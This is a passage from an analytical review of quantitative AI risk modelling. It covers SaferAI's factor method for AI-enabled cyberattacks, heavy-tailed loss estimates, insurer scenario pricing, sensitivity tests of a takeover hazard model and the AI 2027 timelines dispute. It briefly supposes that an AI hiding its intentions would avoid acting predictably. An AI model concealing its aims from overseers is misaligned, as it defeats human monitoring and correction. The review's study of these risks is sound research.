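Underestimating AI progress may be such an error. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median panel expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, with the middle half of answers between 30 and 81 percent. At a constant hazard, 60 percent over 15 years implies about 6 percent in the first year, but OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. A single surprise is weak evidence,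 but the tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If experts expect dangerous capabilities too late, their forecasts for 2030 are probably too low for that reason alone. A modeller has good reason to prefer their forecasts conditional on rapid progress, which avoid this problem.

Long-range forecasts take decades to check. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* draws on research that began in 1988, with results analysed in 2022 and 2023. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35 percent and its superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent, so if none occurs, that will be little evidence that either group's forecast was better.

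## Building risk estimates from scenarios and incident records

An expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe by 2050 has to combine many judgements at once, such as who might cause it, how often they would try and what would stop them. A modeller can instead split one kind of harm into these parts, estimate each one and calculate the total risk. The modeller then doesn't need to choose a growth curve for the total risk, because that curve follows from how the parts grow.

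*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method of this kind. SaferAI, the AI safety organisation that developed it, has tried it in depth only on cyberattacks. The paper suggests that the method would also suit loss of control, but in comments under the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team says it is now taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk. So for now the method cannot replace a hazard curve for AI takeover like Gan's.

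### Four factors multiplied together

For deliberate misuse of AI, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year as a product:

damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

In the invented example below, AI raises each factor by 30 percent, and the total almost triples.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 50 | 65 |
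| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.6 million |

The same multiplication applies to growth over time. If each of the four factors grows by 10 percent a year, their product grows by 46 percent a year and doubles in 1.8 years, although each factor alone takes 7.3 years to double. If each factor instead adds a tenth of its starting value every year, the product follows a fourth-power curve and is 16 times as high after ten years, compared with 45 times in the exponential case.

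For a single catastrophe, the hazard rate is the product of the first three factors. Suppose five groups each make one serious attempt every ten years, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The hazard rate is then 5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 percent a year. If each factor rises by 30 percent, the rate rises to 2.2 percent a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must eventually stop contributing to the growth of risk. Before then it can rise steeply, because most attacks need several steps to work. If an attack has six steps that each succeed 60 percent of the time, the whole attempt succeeds 4.7 percent of the time. Raising every step to 70 percent increases the overall success rate to 11.8 percent, and raising every step to 90 percent increases it to 53 percent. Any further improvement would then less than double the success rate.

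### From benchmark tasks to damage

The first step is to choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard cybersecurity lists give 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues keep a few that are realistic and historically common, or where they expect AI to help most. This selection favours familiar kinds of harm. They accept that bias because they are looking only about 12 months ahead. It would be a serious problem in a model of the next decade.

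They then break each scenario down into the four factors, splitting the chance of success into separate stages of the attack, and estimate a baseline for a world without useful AI. The baseline comes from past cases and published statistics, and an expert reviews it. To test the review, the team gave one expert 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This gives some reassurance that the review catches large errors, although the test involved only one expert and three falsified numbers.

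The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, which are measurements of AI that can stand in for the factors. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can rerun them on a new model. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date.

Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to a factor such as the number of criminal groups, so experts estimate the link. For each factor, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimate what the factor would be if each task were the hardest that attackers' AI could solve more than nine times out of ten. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again. A line drawn through the answers for the different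 tasks gives the factor as a function of the score.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. A regulator could use the resulting spread of possible totals to estimate the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

The simulation mostly treats the factors as independent, which can bias the total. Suppose there are either 10 attackers with a 2 percent chance of success or 30 attackers with a 6 percent chance, and both cases are equally likely. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 1.0. Multiplying the two averages, 20 attackers and 4 percent, gives 0.8. Success probably attracts more attackers, as the paper acknowledges, so assuming independence would tend to make its totals too low.

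### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from e-mail fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. One covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it secret. Its baseline is 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to about $102 million a year.

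The team checked the baseline against a global figure. If every such criminal earned as much as the modelled groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the baseline is roughly the right size, although errors in several factors could be cancelling out.

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in late 2025, which solved 55 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems. It solved 12.5 percent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task the team used from both sets.

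Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached provided estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. The scenario has ten factors and five tasks per factor, so each expert had to provide as many as 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting it to answer as five different security specialists.

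In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI, and amateur e-mail fraud had the largest proportional increase. With the hypothetical AI, damage was considerably higher still. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Those two falls are probably artefacts of Claude's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, although Claude did suggest that current AI might hinder skilled attackers. The formula for quantities sets the mean at (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. With a range of 0.5 to 10 and a most likely value of 1, the mean is 2.4. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 2 lowers the mean to 1.1, even though the most likely value is still 1.

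The uncertainty is much larger than the effect of better AI. For small-company ransomware with late-2025 AI, 90 percent of Claude's simulated totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, and the most likely value is $103 million. With the hypothetical AI, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million. The most likely value therefore not quite doubles, within ranges whose upper ends are about 100 to 200 times their lower ends. (The $102 million baseline is not comparable with these figures, because it multiplies best guesses without a simulation.)

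The human experts expected AI to do far more harm than Claude predicted. Claude's probability estimates were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Claude also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can solve the easier ones too. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on Claude's estimates alone, so they may be far too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

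The team used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, to find out which factors drive the increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success by half, the logarithms of 2 and 1.5 are 0.69 and 0.41, so the number of attackers accounts for 63 percent of the increase. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, partly because Claude predicted that more attempts would attract more police attention. The stage at which attackers most often fail also changed as AI improved. A hazard rule with one fixed exponent for capability, like the power laws in growth models, would miss such changes.

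For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) surveyed a small group of security experts and strong forecasters about worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. When respondents assumed that AI able to do the hardest part of building a worm was widely available, their median probability of at least one attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. The probability of crossing a damage threshold is closer to a hazard rate than expected damage is, and when that probability is low, tripling it roughly triples the hazard rate. But two levels of capability are too few to determine the shape of the curve relating hazard to capability.

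### How a rising score becomes a rising risk curve

The experts' answers link risk to a score, so a modeller also needs a forecast of the score to get a curve of risk over time. The table uses invented answers, in which expected damage is 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the baseline at scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, with straight lines between those points.

| Year | Benchmark score | Damage compared with baseline |
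|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.75 times |
| 2 | 80% | 3 times |
| 3 | 95% | 4.5 times |
| 4 | 99% | 4.9 times |
| 5 and after | 100% | 5 times |

Estimated damage accelerates at first, then levels off because the benchmark has run out of tasks, which makes it look like a logistic curve. AI could keep improving at the same pace or faster without changing the estimate. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, but that can change quickly. Cybench scores rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, and AISI's cyber time horizons have since reached the limit of its tasks.

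Extending the curve beyond the hardest task means guessing its shape, which the method was meant to avoid. In the example, a straight line through the last two points adds 0.1 to the multiple for every percentage point, but scores cannot exceed 100 percent. The modeller has to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

A score can also be a poor guide within the tested range. Models do not always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so two models with the same score may have different abilities. Neither benchmark measures persuasion, which fraud depends on. The experts' estimates of ransomware damage rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, so a forecast depends on which benchmark the modeller assigns to each factor.

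A larger omission is how defenders respond. The cyber study holds their behaviour constant, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster. A critic in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* pointed out that companies spend more on security when they lose more money, and that attackers run out of easy targets. If attempts quadruple but better defences cut the success rate to a quarter of what it was, the number of successful attacks does not change. The critic would prefer to ask experts to estimate total damage directly, since they can account for these reactions.

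SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, with broad ones, each may imagine a different scenario. They agreed that their models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, since the number of attacks could change after the first one. They also said they would like to compare both approaches, which seems the right test. If experts' direct estimate of total damage is five times the calculated one, either the model has left out something important or the experts have combined the parts badly, and researchers can examine the individual factors to look for the cause.

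### What incident records can calibrate

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real harm, which would be a better check than a second set of opinions. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics. A separate research team drew on a larger collection of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, taken from Google's threat intelligence data. Such a count helps researchers choose scenarios, but it does not show how often the attempts succeeded or how much damage they caused.

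Incident counts also depend on who reports them. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their failures, that victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that unnoticed attacks go unreported. Press attention or a new legal duty to report can raise the count even when the number of real incidents stays the same. If real incidents grow by 20 percent a year while the share reported rises from 10 to 30 percent over three years, the recorded number grows more than fivefold, or 73 percent a year. A modeller who fits an exponential to the recorded number will greatly overstate the growth in harm.

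Ransomware is better documented than harm from AI, but sources still disagree about how many victims pay. Chainalysis and the ransomware response firm Coveware put the share at about 30 percent, while a survey by the security company Sophos found that 56 percent paid and recovered their data. The survey may have captured only each company's worst attack. The average recovery cost in the survey rose from about $1.8 million in 2023 to about $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. An exponential fitted to the first two figures would have predicted over $4 million for 2025.

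It is also hard to tell how much AI contributes to attacks. AI capability and the number of attacks are both rising, but that correlation does not show that AI is causing the increase, and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. The most useful test would be a prediction made in advance. One of the SaferAI models implies that each ransomware group will make substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the team expects the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. If the rise does not appear, at least one number in the model is wrong.

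### Extrapolating from small losses to catastrophes

Even a perfect record of small harms would say little about very large ones. Losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, so a few enormous events make up much of the total. A common form for this is a power law, in which the number of incidents per year with losses above x is

n × (x₀/x)^α

Here n is the number of incidents per year with losses above a smaller amount x₀, and the exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 incidents a year cause losses above $1 million. If a modeller estimates α to be 1.5 from 100 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 1.8.

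| Exponent α | Losses above $100 million | Losses above $1 billion | Losses above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 a year | one in 4 years | one in 16,000 years |
| 1.5 | 1 a year | one in 32 years | one in a million years |
| 1.8 | one in 4 years | one in 250 years | one in 63 million years |

All three exponents are compatible with the same data, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than 60 for billion-dollar losses and about 4,000 for trillion-dollar losses.

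The main problem, ahead of statistical error, is that the formula assumes large losses have the same causes as small ones. AI could double the amount of petty fraud every year without making a takeover more likely, and the fitted curve would still show the rate of trillion-dollar losses doubling. Developers might also fix the faults behind most everyday incidents, lowering the incident count, while more capable models made a rare, severe failure more likely.

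The SaferAI method doesn't solve this, because its experts give ranges for average damage, not for the worst single event. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The absence of an event gives a little information. If 30 years pass without a certain kind of attack, a constant hazard above 10 percent a year is unlikely, because the chance of seeing no attack would then be less than 5 percent. But that limit is loose, and it comes from years when AI could not have helped attackers.

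### Written scenarios and insurers' estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have no record. The method is meant to avoid what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is treating the worst event so far as the worst possible. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Writing detailed scenarios moves events from the third group into the second, where people can estimate their risk.

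Under the proposal, one organisation writes a scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters (the people who price risks) estimates its yearly probability and the loss if it happens. The organisation adds the result to its running total, publishes it and writes another scenario. A partial precedent is the US Treasury's request that insurers estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack, specified down to the street corner and the time of day. But that exercise mainly covers losses, so it gives no evidence that insurers can estimate the probability, which is harder to estimate for AI.

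The running total is the sum, over all observed and imagined catastrophes, of probability times average loss. An imagined scenario with a yearly probability of 1 percent and an average loss of $50 billion adds $500 million a year. An analyst outside the exercise who gives imagined events only a fifth of their proper weight misses $400 million of this. Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst underestimates the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the exercise's own estimate. If the underwriters' figures are wrong, the analyst may be closer to the truth. The sum also requires a finite average loss, which a power law with an exponent of 1 or below does not have.

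Separating writers from underwriters is the best part of the idea. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who did not write the story have less reason to believe it. The paper also models underwriters who are as alarmed as the writers. One inflated estimate can then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, particularly in the early rounds. Very specific stories are also hard to assess. The chance of an attack on one street corner at one hour is practically zero, so underwriters have to judge the whole class of events that the story represents, and classes from different stories may overlap.

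The proposal assigns each kind of catastrophe a constant rate, so it doesn't model how risk grows as AI becomes more capable. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a constant rate may suit an AI that is hiding its intentions, since it would avoid acting predictably. The estimated risk can grow only if underwriters revise their numbers or new scenarios are added, and adding scenarios can be misleading. Ten scenarios with a yearly probability of 0.1 percent each add up to about 1 percent. Adding ten more like them doubles the total, even if nothing about AI has changed. To measure growth, underwriters would need to re-estimate the same scenarios each year.

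## Testing how much the answer depends on the form

A sensitivity test measures how much a model's answer changes when an assumption changes. The easiest kind varies one number at a time. A more thorough kind varies all the numbers together and estimates how much of the spread in the answers comes from each. Both keep the equations fixed, so a modeller who wants to measure structural uncertainty has to replace an equation with another plausible one.

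### One number, all the numbers, or the equation

In the invented example below, a hazard rate starts at 0.1 or 0.4 percent a month and doubles every 6 or 12 months. The last two columns give the probability of a catastrophe within three years, first if the hazard keeps doubling and then if it stops rising after 18 months.

| Starting hazard, per month | Doubling time | Hazard keeps doubling | Hazard levels off after 18 months |
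|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 months | 11% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 42% | 19% |
| 0.4% | 12 months | 38% | 28% |
| 0.4% | 6 months | 89% | 56% |

Starting from the 11 percent in the first row, halving the doubling time adds 31 percentage points, and quadrupling the starting hazard adds 27. Making both changes together adds 77 points, 19 more than the sum of their separate effects, and a test that varies one number at a time would miss that difference.

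Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, deal with this by varying everything at once. The index for an input X is

S = Var(E[P | X]) / Var(P)

To calculate the share of the variance in the probability P that an input X explains by itself, a modeller fixes X at one value, averages P over all the other inputs, and repeats this for each value of X. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of P. Any variance left over after adding up the shares for every input comes from interactions between inputs.

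For the hazard that keeps doubling, the average probability is 65 percent with a 6-month doubling time and 25 percent with a 12-month one. The doubling time explains 53 percent of the variance, the starting hazard 44 percent and their interaction 3 percent. This analysis uses only one form, so it cannot measure how much the choice of form matters. To measure that, a modeller can treat the form as a third input, here with two equally likely values.

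| Source of variance | Probability after 3 years | Probability after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hazard | 43% | 25% |
| Doubling time | 36% | 25% |
| Form (keeps doubling or levels off) | 12% | 40% |
| Interactions | 9% | 10% |

The choice of form matters little over three years but more than any other factor over five, because the two curves take time to separate. A modeller who tests a short forecast and then extends it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the form hardly matters. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they reflect the modeller's stated uncertainty as much as anything about AI.

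### Three hazard shapes with the same total

The next test keeps the 75 percent catastrophe probability from Gan's scenario and replaces the hazard curve. F is the capability index, and G is the share of the cumulative hazard that the world has already been through when capability reaches F. Three shapes are:

- hazard spread evenly across capability, G = F
- exponential hazard with exponent 2 ln 3, as in Gan's calibration, G = (9^F − 1)/8
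- hazard that rises as the fourth power of capability, G = F⁵

The last has a fifth power because integrating F⁴ from zero gives F⁵/5. The total cumulative hazard is ln 4, so the risk taken so far is 1 − 4^(−G).

| Capability reached | Even | Exponential | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 52% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 66% | 56% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

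At half the capability range, the risk already taken is 50 percent if the hazard is even, 29 percent if it is exponential and 4 percent if it follows the fourth power. Knowing only that the total risk is 75 percent therefore gives very little idea of when to stop. A government willing to accept a total risk of 10 percent would have to halt development at 8, 22 or 60 percent of the range, respectively. On Gan's full-speed path, which lasts 18 months, those points come at about months 5, 10 and 16.

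After a halt, the risk keeps rising above the figure in the table, because the current model is still running. In Gan's fitted model, half the hazard is state hazard, and the halfway system carries a hazard of about 5 percent a month when development stops. If the lab never restarted and kept up its usual safety research, the eventual risk would be 62 percent instead of 29 percent. Moving the computing power from capability research into safety research would lower it to 47 percent. So the right time to stop depends on the split between state and step hazard as well as on the shape.

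### Checks on a fitted scenario

In several tests of the scenario, Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise both that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no capability milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research could cut the hazard by that factor in 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30 months for the whole takeoff. Research productivity must therefore be at least 0.57 (17.2/30) times its fitted value for any policy to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. At 0.69 times the fitted value or above, a lab can meet both by spending a year on safety research alone and then repeating the full-speed path, with all its spare computing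 power going to safety.

The first check doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months and refits the model.

| Result | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum productivity for any policy | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Productivity at which the learn-first policy works | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Five-year value to customers that the learn-first policy gives up | 13% | 43% |
| Effect of the ceiling on catastrophe probability if research is half as productive | up 6.6 points | down 0.3 points |
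| Best month to start a year's pause if half of safety knowledge goes out of date | 2.1 | 21.3 |

All the comparisons keep their direction except the effect of the ceiling when research is half as productive. The sizes of the differences change much more. Customers lose over three times as much, because they get nothing for 48 of the 60 months. The best time to start a pause moves from near the beginning to past the middle, although waiting until then gains only about one percentage point.

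Another check drops the assumption that danger ends when takeoff ends. In one version, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes after takeoff. In another, the final model's state hazard continues and falls only as safety research goes on. Both versions keep the total risk at full speed at 75 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each of four rules cuts from the probability of catastrophe with 12 months of delay.

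| Rule | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter comes later | State hazard continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Pause with extra safety research | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| Research only with older AI models | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

The first two rules move computing power into safety early, and their benefit hardly changes. The other two delay development late in takeoff. Safety knowledge gained at that stage helps little if the danger is about to end, but a lot if it continues. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the first two rules always reduce risk by at least 15 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from raising risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74.

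Gan also lowers the full-speed risk to 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets the same minimum productivity, 0.57, every time. This is because the test shrinks the ceiling in proportion to the hazard, so the lab always has to cut the final hazard by a factor of 57. The unchanged result is therefore not evidence of robustness. The last column below uses the same formula to give the minimum productivity when the ceiling stays at its original level, which Gan doesn't study.

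| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Matching ceiling, per month | Minimum productivity, matching ceiling | Minimum productivity, original ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.92% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 1.02% | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.18% | 0.57 | 0.11 |

A regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable risk would want to use the last column, where the promise gets much easier to keep as the risk falls.

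Whether a ceiling lowers or raises the risk can depend on what is held fixed. Suppose the productivity of safety research is half its fitted value. If each model stays as dangerous as before, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. Gan instead rescales the hazards so that the full-speed risk remains 75 percent, and then the same ceiling raises it to 81.6 percent. A ceiling can raise the risk because a lab with weak safety research has to go slowly for a long time to stay under it, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high one over a few.

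Holding the hazards fixed makes sense for someone who has independent reasons to think the models are that dangerous, while rescaling makes sense for someone who trusts the 75 percent but is unsure what lies behind it. The lab is more than two years late either way, so the missed deadline is the more robust finding.

None of these checks replaces the exponential or varies its exponent. Replacing the exponential with each of the two other shapes from the previous test, while refitting the safety yield and keeping the original ceiling, gives a minimum productivity of 0.43 for an even hazard and 0.69 for the fourth power. Gan concludes that a regulator who cannot rule out half the fitted productivity cannot keep both promises. This conclusion still holds, narrowly, if the takeoff is twice as long, but it no longer follows if the hazard is even across capability.

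### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines

The best-documented argument about a growth curve in this field concerns the timelines model behind AI 2027, which forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. Lifland gave 45 percent weight to the model's super-exponential form, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

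In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One complaint was that the starting horizon has no effect on when the model's curve becomes infinite, which in this case is after 45 months. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for a superhuman coder was still as early as 2035. The shrinkage does affect the date, but the original code fixed it at 10 percent with no uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, describes a cruder test by another reader of the code, who had already set the probability of super-exponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

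The critique's own structural test is more useful. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. The super-exponential curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves that could be defended by arguing for or against particular data points, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

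| Curve | 1.5-month horizon (Jurkovic) | 10-year horizon (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid 2026 | mid 2026 |
| AI 2027's super-exponential, with Jurkovic's values | mid 2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid 2027 | mid 2029 |
| Gradually accelerating, fitted to all data | mid 2029 | mid 2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a 10-hour ceiling | never | never |

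titotal endorses none of them. With the best models at about a working week in November 2026, the first two have turned out too fast, which still leaves a range from 2027 to never.

The critique also found an error in the model's formula for how much AI speeds up AI research. The code set research at 1.1 times its unaided pace at the start and 8.5 times once there was a superhuman coder, and used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, at the halfway point. Extended back to 2022, this gave a pace of about 0.6 times the unaided one, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. The intended formula takes the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and adds 1, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point. Because the speed-up applied to every curve, even the model's "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially.

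The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the other criticisms. It published its full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December 2025. Correcting the speed-up formula alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic and some of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

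The team now thinks 45 percent was too little weight for super-exponential growth. Lifland's main reason is still the argument that horizons must eventually become infinite. On the objection about nanosecond starting horizons, the team replies that a modeller who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each took 10 percent less time than the one before, with the last few approaching today's 4.5 months, the first would take about 16 years, and reaching an infinite horizon would take about 163 years in total.

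That is a good answer to the Reddit user's test, which changed one number and left another at a value that no longer made sense. But it is a weaker defence of the original model, whose code did not link the two numbers and whose shrinkage rested on little evidence. In the reply, the team admits it never checked the model against past data before publishing. With the bug fixed, the super-exponential version fits the past much better, which the team puts down to luck. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomes the exchange as the way such models improve, which seems fair given how much the corrections changed.

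The team's later AI Futures Model keeps the form, with a median shrinkage of 8 percent per doubling. Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without knowing what his estimates would imply, and found the form too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because nothing equally simple fitted better. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo reported new medians for when an Automated Coder would arrive, defined as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

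| Version | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 time-horizon model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | not given |
| Same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 | not given |
| AI Futures Model, as first published | Automated Coder | early 2032 | late 2029 |
| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2030 | mid 2028 |

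The milestones differ, so only the changes within each model are comparable. The 2026 revision used new numbers in the same equations. METR's new task suite and newly tested models led Kokotajlo to cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. In the bare form, with each doubling 8 percent shorter than the last, the blow-up comes after 12.5 times the first doubling time, so cutting the first doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the blow-up forward by 19 months. A steeper form makes a forecast more sensitive to its inputs, which is one reason to expect these dates to keep shifting substantially.

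### Uncertain steps in a chain

Some estimates of catastrophic risk multiply the probabilities of several steps that must all happen, instead of using a growth curve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this structure in an influential 2021 report. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), a health economist's entry for a forecasting contest, examined what happens when the probability of each step is itself uncertain.

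Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginal experts. Their average answers for the six steps ranged from 57 to 97 percent, with a product of 18.7 percent. When asked directly for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, given that someone builds human-level AI, they gave 23.2 percent on average. Froolow then many times drew a random answer for each step from the spread of responses and multiplied the answers together. The resulting best estimate was 1.6 percent, and more than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent.

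A smaller example shows how the figure can fall so far. Suppose catastrophe needs three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent.

| Steps at 90% | Share of draws | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

In half of the draws the risk is below 1 percent, because one or two low values are enough to make the product small. But the average over all the draws is 12.5 percent, the product of three averages of 50 percent. In the survey too, the mean risk stays at about 18.7 percent however widely the answers spread, provided the draws are independent. The 1.6 percent therefore describes a typical world, not the average across worlds.

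Someone who has to bet without knowing which world they live in should use the average risk across possible worlds. Froolow's claim that the field systematically overestimates the risk therefore doesn't follow from the statistics alone. The practical advice is better supported, because if most of the risk is in a minority of worlds, research that reveals which kind of world we are in is valuable.

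Drawing each step separately also assumes the answers are unrelated. If one underlying fact, such as how hard alignment is, made the probabilities of all three steps in the example high or low together, the average risk would be 36.5 percent, almost three times as high. Froolow also lists faults in the survey, including ambiguous questions and no way for respondents to state their own uncertainty.

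The result depends most on the assumption that several things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it. If safety needs three steps with the same 90-or-10 uncertainty, the average risk becomes 87.5 percent, and in half of the draws it is above 99 percent. Under the original assumption, the same method puts the risk in a typical world close to zero.

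In a companion study, Froolow tested the effect of changing the model's structure. Carlsmith's chain doesn't model when events happen, so Froolow used dates drawn from the survey to simulate which would come first, a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

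The timing matters because the survey's median dates were close, at 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. A model that used only the medians would have alignment arrive too late every time. About a fifth of respondents expected alignment to come first, and the race model gives their answers some weight. In the same model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

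Part of the fall only reflects probability moving to other disasters that happen sooner. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes all danger, and assumes that progress towards it is limited by time, when the limit might be money or expertise. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the chance of catastrophe, in which case the model counts it twice. Froolow concedes several of these points and presents the numbers as a demonstration that model structure deserves more attention. The demonstration works even if 6.7 percent is no more reliable an estimate than 9.8 percent.

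### Averaging over several forms

If a modeller cannot choose one curve from the evidence, they can give each a weight and average the results. The answer depends heavily on which quantity they average. The next example uses three of the earlier growth curves. Capability starts at 1, and the monthly hazard rate is 0.001 percent multiplied by capability.

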